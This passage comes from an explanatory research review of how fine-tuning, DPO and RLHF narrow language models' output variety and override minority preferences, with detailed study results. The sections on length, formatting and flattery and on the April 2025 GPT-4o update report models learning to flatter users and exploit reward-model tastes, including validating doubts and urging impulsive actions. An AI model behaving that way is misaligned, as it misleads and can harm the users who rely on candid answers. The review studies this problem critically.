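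Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap between what a model can describe and what it does. They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 78% of the time. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 about half the time. When they asked it to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A every time, although it could write out the distribution correctly.

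Writing out that distribution is easy because the prompt states it. Jang and colleagues ran a more informative test on 100 opinion-survey questions, in which the model had to estimate how Americans had answered. In the usual method, GPT-4o plays 100 different people and answers once as each. On average, 46% of these answers would have had to change to match the real survey. The figure fell to 22% when Jang and colleagues asked once for the whole distribution. This request works much like Verbalized Sampling, and the two performed about equally well on these questions.

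OLMo-2 also became worse at sampling from stated distributions at each stage of training. Its average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. DPO raised the error about as much as SFT did, which fits the view that preferences matter. But the error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 between the base and assistant versions of Mistral 7B, whose public description mentions SFT but not RLHF. Evidently, training can remove much of a model's ability to sample even without a reward model.

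### Other prompts, and the disappearing temperature setting

Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* is a prompting method intended to correct the sampling itself. The model first writes a random string, then uses it to choose an answer, such as heads or tails. With reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, Sakana AI reports accuracy close to that of real random sampling. Jang and colleagues had little success when they gave GPT-4o an explicit sampling procedure, because the random number it generated was itself skewed. A long string leaves more room for chance than a single number, which may explain part of the difference.

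Varying the question can help too. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, rephrased the survey questions and moved the description of the simulated person, the error fell from 46% to 36%. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

Asking a model for unlikely text is less dependable. Nik Khah and Bahreini told Zephyr to write a story that it would give a probability below 10%. The results were no less predictable than ordinary stories when measured using another model. Zephyr had written about apocalypses and hidden rooms, which are perhaps typical of a language model's output when it is asked for an unusual story. The test used a single-story request and a small model, so it is weak evidence about Verbalized Sampling in large models, but it shows that a model's stated probabilities need not match the real ones.

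Users once had a simpler tool, the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next token. A higher value makes rarer tokens more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that combining a higher temperature with Verbalized Sampling gave a better balance of variety and quality. But temperature cannot fix a badly collapsed model. For some of Jang and colleagues' targets, GPT-4o assigned so much probability to its first choice that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature near 17, when the maximum was 2. Higher temperatures also make the output less coherent.

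Several of the newest models no longer let developers change the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature and two related settings, top_p and top_k, and warns that some values cause an error. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says temperature must be 1.0 or unset. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature unless they have turned reasoning off, which some smaller models in the family allow but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept the settings but ignore them. For users of these models, prompting is now the main way to get more varied answers. People who run open models themselves can still change the temperature.

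### Length, formatting and flattery

Raters and reward models also favour features other than familiarity. In the human preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers were slightly longer than rejected ones and slightly more positive and supportive in tone, though each feature had only a limited influence on its own. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists others that reward models can favour regardless of quality, including bold text and exclamation marks.

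A weak taste can have a large effect after training. Suppose people choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 52% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this amounts to a reward gap of 0.08. If both answers start equally likely, training makes the longer one 2.2 times as likely as the shorter one with β = 0.1, and about 3,000 times as likely with β = 0.01. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the training data.

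These tastes narrow a model differently from typicality bias, which favours whatever the model already tends to write. A taste for length favours long answers, whatever the idea. The model may keep all its metaphors for time but explain each one in five paragraphs with bold headings. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the possibility that reward models favour the style of particular model families, which would be closer to typicality bias. Its results point to Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whose outputs are common in preference datasets.

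Developers can try to remove a known bias, but some of these features are partly useful. For example, some requests need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which two methods of reducing length bias also made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on requests where raters wanted the longer answer. Correcting one bias may also shift the problem to another. If reward models favour both length and bold text, a penalty on length leaves bold text as an easy way to score well.

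Flattery is harder to correct because it depends on the user. A flattering model agrees with one person that a business plan is brilliant and with another that the same plan is hopeless. Its answers may vary a great deal in content, but they are all agreeable. Preference data often reward such agreement, but other kinds of training can also produce it. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a study of five models in which SFT on warmer conversations alone increased their endorsement of users' false beliefs by about 40%.

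### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, it was clear something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

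OpenAI trained GPT-4o by reinforcement learning with several reward signals rather than a single evaluator. These included signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably also strengthened the shift towards sycophancy.

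OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers show how such an interaction could work. Suppose that a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have 30% of the weight, the candid answer has the higher combined score, 0.76 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68, although the scores on each signal are unchanged. With β = 0.01 and equal starting probabilities, the model gives the candid answer about 1,100 times as often as the flattering one at the 30% weight, and the flattering answer about 55 times as often as the candid one at 40%.

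OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not publish an experiment that removed the new signal and kept the other changes. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller account, it blamed several changes and added that memory made flattery worse in some cases.

The checks before release also failed. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because a trial with a small group of users seemed to show that they liked it. But such trials partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to please users by flattering them would be expected to do well. OpenAI has since promised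 to add tests for flattery and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

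## The view that one reward overrides minority preferences

Even a reward model that isn't biased towards length or flattery has to give each answer a single score, and people may disagree about what that score should be. Critics argue that the score averages people's preferences although nobody has decided how much each group should count. Reinforcement learning can then train the system to give the answer the majority prefers almost every time.

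### How one reward averages many people

Suppose 80% of raters always prefer answer A and 20% always prefer answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting rewards predict that A wins 80% of comparisons, so A's reward must exceed B's by ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The weights in the average that Chakraborty and colleagues describe depend only on who supplied the data. A developer who recruits most raters from one country therefore gives that country most of the influence, perhaps without meaning to. With many answers, there may be no set of rewards that reproduces the average exactly, in which case training finds the closest fit.

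The minority can be different people for different preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that one user may be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style all at once. If 80% of people share the majority taste on each of these and the tastes are independent, only 51% share it on all three. With ten such features, only 11% share it on all ten.

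### From a majority to near-unanimity

In the closed-form solution, a reward gap of ln 4 multiplies the ratio between A and B by exp(ln 4/β), which equals 4 to the power 1/β. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the trained model favours A as follows:

| β | 80% of raters prefer A | 51% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
| 0.1 | about a million to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
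| 0.01 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ to 1 | 55 to 1 |

Only β = 1 preserves the raters' proportions. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1 and notes that the same effect removes harmless variety. If 55% of people prefer one of two synonyms, the model uses it about seven times as often as the other at β = 0.1, and about 500 million times as often at β = 0.01.

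Amplifying the majority's preference does some good when the minority is mistaken. If 80% of raters pick the correct answer to a sum and 20% make a mistake, a model that nearly always gives the majority's answer is better than one that is wrong a fifth of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept this. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the preference dataset they used, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. But the comparisons don't show which disagreements are errors and which reflect different values.

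Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the amplification, although without any penalty the model would always choose A. Their more precise point is that the penalty does two jobs with one weight. It rewards randomness in the model's answers, measured by entropy, and it discourages answers that the reference model finds unlikely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, τ. If a share p of raters prefers an answer to its only rival, the optimum becomes

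π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/τ) · p^(1/τ)

With τ = 1, the 80/20 split stays at 4 to 1 if the reference model gives both options equal probability. If the reference model favours one option, a small β limits its influence. For example, β = 0.1 reduces a 9-to-1 lead in the reference model to about 1.25 to 1.

Soft Preference Learning was tested on Mistral-7B, a small open model. On factual multiple-choice questions, ordinary DPO made the model more overconfident than it had been after SFT. Raising τ brought its confidence closer to its accuracy, which stayed similar. Since only τ changed, this is good evidence that the sharpening happens in real training. But full proportionality lowered the quality of answers, and the best results came from values of τ between β and 1. On the hardest school mathematics problems, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, while DPO did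 best on easy and medium problems.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for training that virtually disregards minority preferences. They argue that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the KL penalty carries over the reference model's biases.

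For example, 80% of people may prefer A, while the reference model gives A a probability of 1% and B 99%. At β = 1, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to 0.01 × 0.8 and 0.99 × 0.2, so it gives A only 4% of the time, and the collapse overrides the majority. Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence but amplifies the majority's preference, so in general no single value of β removes both distortions. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the same term for the simpler case in which training has no penalty and the model always gives the highest-scoring answer.

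Xiao and colleagues tested whether collapse occurs in practice by generating pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the reason, because each extra word makes an exact text less probable. If so, the result is little evidence about opinions, because a model may express a view often while giving any particular long statement of it a tiny probability.

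Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy:

maximise: E[r(x, y) − log π(y given x)]

The optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), so a reward gap of ln 4 between two answers makes one exactly four times as likely as the other. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum, the entropy term is the only one that makes the model match the reward model's preferences. Its weight must be exactly 1 because the comparisons already fix the scale of the rewards.

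Applied directly, the method produced unreadable text. OPT-1.3B, a small model, had a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each step. The entropy term rewards the model for spreading its probability across all possible strings of words, and nearly all of them are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the term only to answers with high enough probability under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This restores readable text, but the reference model again influences which answers can appear.

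The corrected version brought Llama-2-7B closer to the reward model's preferences. The average KL divergence between them fell from 2.23 to 1.57 at β = 1, but only from 1.53 to 1.33 at the more usual β = 0.1. The corrected β = 1 model also wrote answers more than twice as long as ordinary RLHF did. Its measured entropy was lower, at 0.79 against 1.05, so the closer match didn't make its output more varied. Xiao and colleagues did not ask people whether the matched models served them better.

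### The MaxMin-RLHF theorem

Preference matching keeps a single reward and changes how training uses it. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that the single reward is itself the problem. They start from a lower bound on the difference between the parameters of the fitted reward, φ, and those of the reward that describes group u, φ_u:

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

Here η(u) is the group's share of the comparisons, and D is the upper limit on the size of the features the reward model uses to calculate its score. ε measures how unusual the group is: the distance between its preferences and those of a comparison group, minus the largest such distance for any other group. With only two groups, ε is the distance between them, so in the 80/20 example the bound is four times as large for the minority as for the majority.

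The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, that data is unlimited and that a single group is the most distant. The "impossibility" theorem then extends the result to the trained language model. It compares how well this model serves a group with how well a model trained only for that group would. The guaranteed shortfall is larger for small or unusual groups, and smaller when β is large.

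But such a shortfall may be unavoidable for any single model. When groups want incompatible things, a model with no information about who is asking will fail to satisfy at least one of them, however many reward models its developers used. The theorem therefore doesn't show that several rewards would work better than one. Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments test that more directly.

### Serving the worst-off group

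In a small experiment, GPT-2 wrote film reviews. A majority, who supplied 80% of the comparisons, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. A review can be both positive and short, but RLHF with a single reward produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

MaxMin-RLHF, their remedy, first learns several reward models. The developer chooses the number of groups, assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Reinforcement learning then maximises the score of the worst-off group:

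maximise over π: min over u of {E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)}

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and updates the language model to raise that score. With GPT-2, this produced reviews that were both positive and concise.

In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 simulated raters with different preferences. When two groups supplied equal amounts of data, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72% for that group and 42% for the minority, which is worse than chance. Even at a ratio of 2 to 1, accuracy for the minority fell to 49%.

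Chakraborty and colleagues then trained language models for three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared their answers to 50 requests with those of the original Tulu2-7B, according to each group's tastes. The table gives the win rates for the second group in each pair, which was the minority when the sizes were unequal:

| Pair | One reward, 10 to 1 | One reward, equal groups | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
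| P1 | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF also did slightly better for the first group than either single-reward model shown here. But it apparently learned its rewards from groups of equal size, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The advantage there is 2 to 8 points, and 50 requests are too few to measure that precisely. The simulated groups were also unusually easy to separate, since the method sorted every rater correctly after four rounds.

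Comparisons alone cannot establish which group is worst off, because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the gaps between rewards within each group. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards would leave that group's predicted choices unchanged but could change which group has the lowest score. MaxMin-RLHF therefore also needs a way to put different groups' scores on a common scale.

### When the minority is small

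In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell, and the minority did roughly as well as the majority only when its share reached about 20%. A reward model trained only on a small group's comparisons has little data, so MaxMin-RLHF may be maximising a poor estimate of what that group wants.

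SharedRep-RLHF learns a set of common features from everyone's comparisons and estimates only the weights on those features separately for each group. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on film reviews, with a majority that wanted short reviews and a minority that wanted positive and short ones, and on school mathematics. In the mathematics test, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority liked brief solutions and the minority liked detailed ones. The minority's average scores were as follows:

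| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helps most when the minority is small. In mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%. Mukherjee and colleagues again constructed the groups, this time giving them a taste in common, which suits their method. The 20% figure is not a general threshold either, because their analysis shows that the error depends on how many comparisons a group supplies, and a group with 1% of a million comparisons still supplies 10,000.

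*PAFO* (2026) handles scarce data differently, by training a reward model on everyone's comparisons and then training a copy further on each minority's data. This requires labels for each person's group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that real preferences may not form stable groups. It proposes a small set of reward models that together reproduce the full spread of judgements, without assigning anyone to a group.

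### Tests with real raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related requests on qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The participants disagreed on 85% of the answers. Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models on equal amounts of data from contrasting groups.

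The groups' preferences carried over to the models, but the differences between models were modest. Training on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 percentage points, as did training on ratings from White rather than Black raters. Training on women's rather than men's ratings lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44. A separate reward for each demographic group would still average over many conflicting preferences.

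Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, and training on each answer's average rating reduced it by 0.229. The reduction was only 0.158 with majority voting, and 0.039 when training used only answers on which all raters agreed. Averaging did much better than majority voting, perhaps because a minority's ratings change the average but not the outcome of the vote. However, GPT-4o-mini scored the models' toxicity, so the result does not show whether the raters in the minority were happier with the answers.

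*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines real disagreements over whether social media posts are hateful or merely offensive. Its results suggest that training a classifier on majority votes makes it overconfident about the posts on which people disagree. With three raters per post, the data cannot separate differences in values from careless ratings, and the extension to RLHF reward models is still a hypothesis. The most direct test of the argument would be to vary the size of a real minority and measure how well the trained model serves it, which neither this study nor Ali and colleagues' did.

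## The view that narrowing begins before any reward is applied

Some of the loss of variety appears before training uses any reward. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described strangely uniform answers from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Its author added a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. A reply written at Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. Asked for a random number, text-davinci-002 favoured 97, while text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF, did not. A commenter objected that randomness in the next word is a poor guide to whether whole poems or stories come out alike, and found the RLHF model's poems far more uniform.

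Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with RLHF. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then applied RLHF using about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries from each model for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, although a measure of how often the summaries contradicted one another showed no clear difference. A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further, which is the opposite of what the closed-form solution suggests.

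Kirk and colleagues also examined models trained to follow general instructions, and found no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspected the cause was their measures, which suit short texts better than long ones. Another possible cause is that the SFT model was trained on example answers from text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, and may have learned its narrowness by imitation.

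### Similarity after each stage

Fortier and colleagues argue that base models already favour a few answers, and that later training reveals and strengthens these preferences. They gave 100 open-ended requests to four models, fifty times each, at three stages of training. The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
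|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Answers were already similar after SFT, and many read as paraphrases of one another. For example, in the SFT samples that Fortier and colleagues print, all four models compared time to a river. DPO then raised similarity in every model, while RLVR changed it little.

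Fortier and colleagues call the later increases in similarity modest, which fits Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3. If the distance between two answers is 1 minus their similarity, DPO cut the remaining distance by about a third in each Tülu model and by 13% to 15% in each Olmo model. The Tülu scores after SFT are also close to those Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing different ideas, so they do not alone show that a model has converged on one idea.

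The table also omits the base models, because they need special prompts to answer requests at all. It therefore shows that much similarity exists before preference training, but not how much of it SFT created.

The requests that produced the most uniform answers after SFT mostly remained the most uniform later, with rank correlations between successive stages of 0.87 to 0.99. Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training raises similarity without changing which requests are affected. But some requests leave less room for variety. One asks for a sentence ending in "apple", and answers to it would probably be more alike than most under any kind of training.

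### Adding metaphors to the training data

To find out what SFT itself does, Fortier and colleagues ran it themselves on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. They used 950 general examples from the existing LIMA dataset and added 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 was about the five topics they planned to test (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used images likely to come up for those topics. The model could therefore learn the format from the metaphors without being given an answer.

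The fine-tuned model still used some images more often than others. In 100 attempts at each topic, the most common image accounted for 39% of the metaphors on average. It was a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt, a map for language and a compass for hope. The fine-tuning data contained no such metaphors, so the bias towards these images probably came from the base model.

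Fortier and colleagues then trained new versions with one extra metaphor for each topic, using an image that was already common, one that was rare, or one that the model had never produced:

| Image in the extra example | Share of outputs using it afterwards |
|---|---|
| The most common one | 48% to 92%, depending on the topic |
| The sixth most common | 1% to 12% |
| A food the model had never used | None |

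The foods included a sandwich for time and a cupcake for nostalgia. After training on "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon", the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Updating all of the model's weights, rather than a small set of added ones, gave the same result.

They conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. Their next test shows that this is too strong, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor once the data contained five to seven copies of it, less than 1% of the examples.

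The whole pattern could arise from ordinary learning. Suppose that training on one example multiplies the odds of its image by ten. An image that starts at 39% rises to 86%, one that starts at 2% rises to 17%, and one that starts at one in 100,000 rises only to about one in 10,000, so 100 attempts would almost certainly not produce it. On this account, the model doesn't resist new ideas, and more copies of the example would eventually make even the rarest image common.

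This still supports part of the argument. A real assistant was probably already likely to produce most of the images it overuses, so a few examples could be enough to entrench them. However, Fortier and colleagues found that an image's frequency in pretraining text did not by itself predict whether the model would favour it, so the origin of these preferences remains unclear.

### Convergence in base models

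The strongest evidence that narrowing begins earlier comes from models that Fortier and colleagues did not train. They asked three base models to complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Llama's completions varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same sentence, imitating the opening of an assistant's reply. Llama now compared time to a river in 87% of completions, while Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% and Qwen3 did so in 76%. Results for other topics were less extreme. Llama's most common metaphor for language, a bridge, appeared in 21% of its completions.

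A base model can therefore give narrow answers without SFT or any reward. But a few words of context can change how narrow they are. In another test, Fortier and colleagues showed Llama three example metaphors before asking for one about time. When the examples were well known, Llama compared time to a river or a thief in 99% of its answers. When they were less conventional, this fell to 29%, and the rest were spread over 26 other images.

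A good text predictor should continue a text in the style of what came before. A list of clichés probably continues with another cliché, and a cheerful assistant's reply probably continues with the sort of metaphor that assistants write. The base model can produce this narrow range of text, but in other contexts it can produce more varied text. Training it as an assistant makes one kind of context, and the answers that go with it, the default.

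Training also affects which answer a model narrows to. With the assistant-style opening, Llama's most common answers for nostalgia, language and hope were a time machine, a bridge and a light. After SFT on the 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, they were a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the most common answers for time and doubt stayed the same. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations, and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

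### Three ways of training Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured the base model as well as later stages of training. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics, programming and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each request and measured the average embedding distance between them. For models that reason before answering, they compared only the final answers.

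All the versions come from the same base model, but their developers trained them along three lines:

- The Think line began with SFT on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- The Instruct line took the Think model after SFT and fine-tuned it again, on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. It then went through DPO and RLVR.
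- The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO. Its six models learned by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, programming, following instructions or a mixture.

The table shows how much variety each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
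| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

In both model lines that included SFT, SFT removed more variety than DPO and reinforcement learning combined. DPO removed far more variety in the Instruct line than in the Think line, probably because the Think line had little left by then. The same algorithm can therefore remove a little variety or a lot, depending on the training that came before it.

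The Instruct line's 38% loss is relative to the base model, but the line started from the Think model after SFT, when variety had already fallen to 38% of the base model's level. The second round of SFT raised it to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the wider range of sources, but note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own. In either case, SFT increased variety here, so imitation doesn't always narrow a model.

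The averages also hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Lost in SFT, Think | Lost in SFT, Instruct | Kept at the end, Think | Kept at the end, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 66% | 8% | 21% | 33% |
| Predicting what a program does | 60% | 9% | 38% | 26% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 80% | 37% | 20% | 18% |
| Stories | 56% | 49% | 37% | 37% |
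| Contested values | 75% | 65% | 22% | 22% |
| Varied requests from real users | 52% | 61% | 52% | 35% |

On stories and contested values, where variety matters most, the Instruct line lost only slightly less variety during SFT than the Think line, and both ended at the same level. The wider range of sources seems to have helped mainly on summaries and on questions with definite answers.

Embedding distance may also miss some disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues used a second model to judge whether sampled answers contradicted one another. A score above 1 means more contradiction than agreement. On contested values, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. The Think model's answers looked alike but still made conflicting claims. The score does not show whether such conflicts reflect a range of views or simple inconsistency.

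### Switching off the reasoning

The Think models might give uniform answers because they reach the same conclusion each time they reason. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section, which forced the models to answer at once. They report that variety did not recover on any task, and conclude that the narrowing is stored in the models' weights.

The results support this for most tasks. On school mathematics, the average distance was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, although removing reasoning reduced accuracy from 93% to 75%. On stories, removing reasoning raised the average distance only from 0.199 to 0.245, compared with 0.540 for the base model.

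The claim of no recovery on any task is wrong, because variety does recover in summaries, where the reasoning seems to keep the answers alike. Without reasoning, the distance between the Think model's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, which is 91% of the base model's level, and the distance between its summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles rose from 0.091 to 0.220. Much of this added variety may come from worse summaries, since an AI judge preferred the model's Reddit summaries to the reference summaries 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it.

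### Wrong answers and narrowing among right ones

A model that stops making mistakes loses some variety, because wrong answers can differ in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable results to try to separate this effect from narrowing among correct answers. They measured the average distance between all 16 answers to a request, then between only the correct ones. They call the fall in the second distance, as a share of the fall in the first, genuine narrowing.

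On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the average distance between all answers fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.069 in the finished Instruct model, a drop of 0.222. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.196 to 0.058, a drop of 0.138. Genuine narrowing is therefore 0.138/0.222, or 62% of the total. Yet Karouzos and colleagues give 38%, which is exactly the remainder, so they may have swapped the two parts. The same calculation for the other tasks gives results closer to theirs:

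| Task | Genuine narrowing, as stated | Calculated from average distances, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) | 83.4% | 91% |
| Mathematics, three sets | 57% to 64% | 60% to 70% |
| Short programming problems (MBPP) | 38% | 62% |
| Programming functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% | 10% |

The share is high for IFEval because its checks cover requirements such as format and leave the content open. Answers that pass can still differ widely, so removing failures explains little of the lost variety. But on HumanEval, almost all of the lost variety was in wrong answers.

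These shares are rough. A request counts towards the second measure only if the model answers it correctly at least twice. The base model rarely manages this on hard problems, so its correct answers come from an easier set of problems than the finished model's do. The method also does not work for stories or contested values, which have no agreed correct answers. It therefore does not settle whether the lost variety was mostly error in the areas where people care most about variety.

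Variety among correct solutions is useful in mathematics because developers can sample several solutions and take the most common final answer, a method called voting. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without reasoning each had a single-attempt accuracy of about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as varied as the Think model's, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for the Think model.

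### How much the examples matter

The two studies of Olmo 3 lead to different advice. Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse fine-tuning data would directly solve the problem, because the preferences already exist in the base model. Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking examples from many models, and advise against using only one or two when variety matters.

Part of the disagreement is about scale. Fortier and colleagues added a handful of metaphors to about a thousand examples, and say they did not test larger changes to the data. Karouzos and colleagues compared datasets of more than two million examples. A dataset that large can contain thousands of examples of a rare kind of answer, far more than the few copies that were enough to teach a model about sandwiches.

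Neither study isolates the effect of data diversity. The Think and Instruct lines differ in their data sources, their starting points and whether their examples contain reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues also concede that the two lines ended with similar variety, and suggest that data affect when a model narrows more than how narrow it ends up. This puts them closer to Fortier and colleagues than their advice implies.

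*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tests what happens when the examples do contain the desired variety. It measures variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split evenly between two options, that probability is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If a model splits 90% to 10%, it is 0.82. Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives a ratio of 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and one below 1 means it is too varied.

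They show that SFT can err in either direction. Let p be the human distribution of answers and q the distribution that a model learns, which differs from one training run to the next. If b is the average error, so that the average of q is p + b, then

E[Σq²] − Σp² = variance of q + Σb² + 2Σpb

Here the sums run over the possible answers, and the variance is added up over them. The first two terms on the right can't be negative, so they can only increase narrowness. For example, if people split 50–50 and training on a small sample gives 70–30 half the time and 30–70 the other half, the average is correct, but each model has a matching probability of 0.58 rather than 0.5.

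The last term can be negative. If people split 90–10 and a model that started at 50–50 has only reached 70–30, the model's matching probability is 0.58, compared with 0.82 for people. The model's answers are too varied because it hasn't yet learned how much people agree.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the error:

|Σp² − Σq²| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

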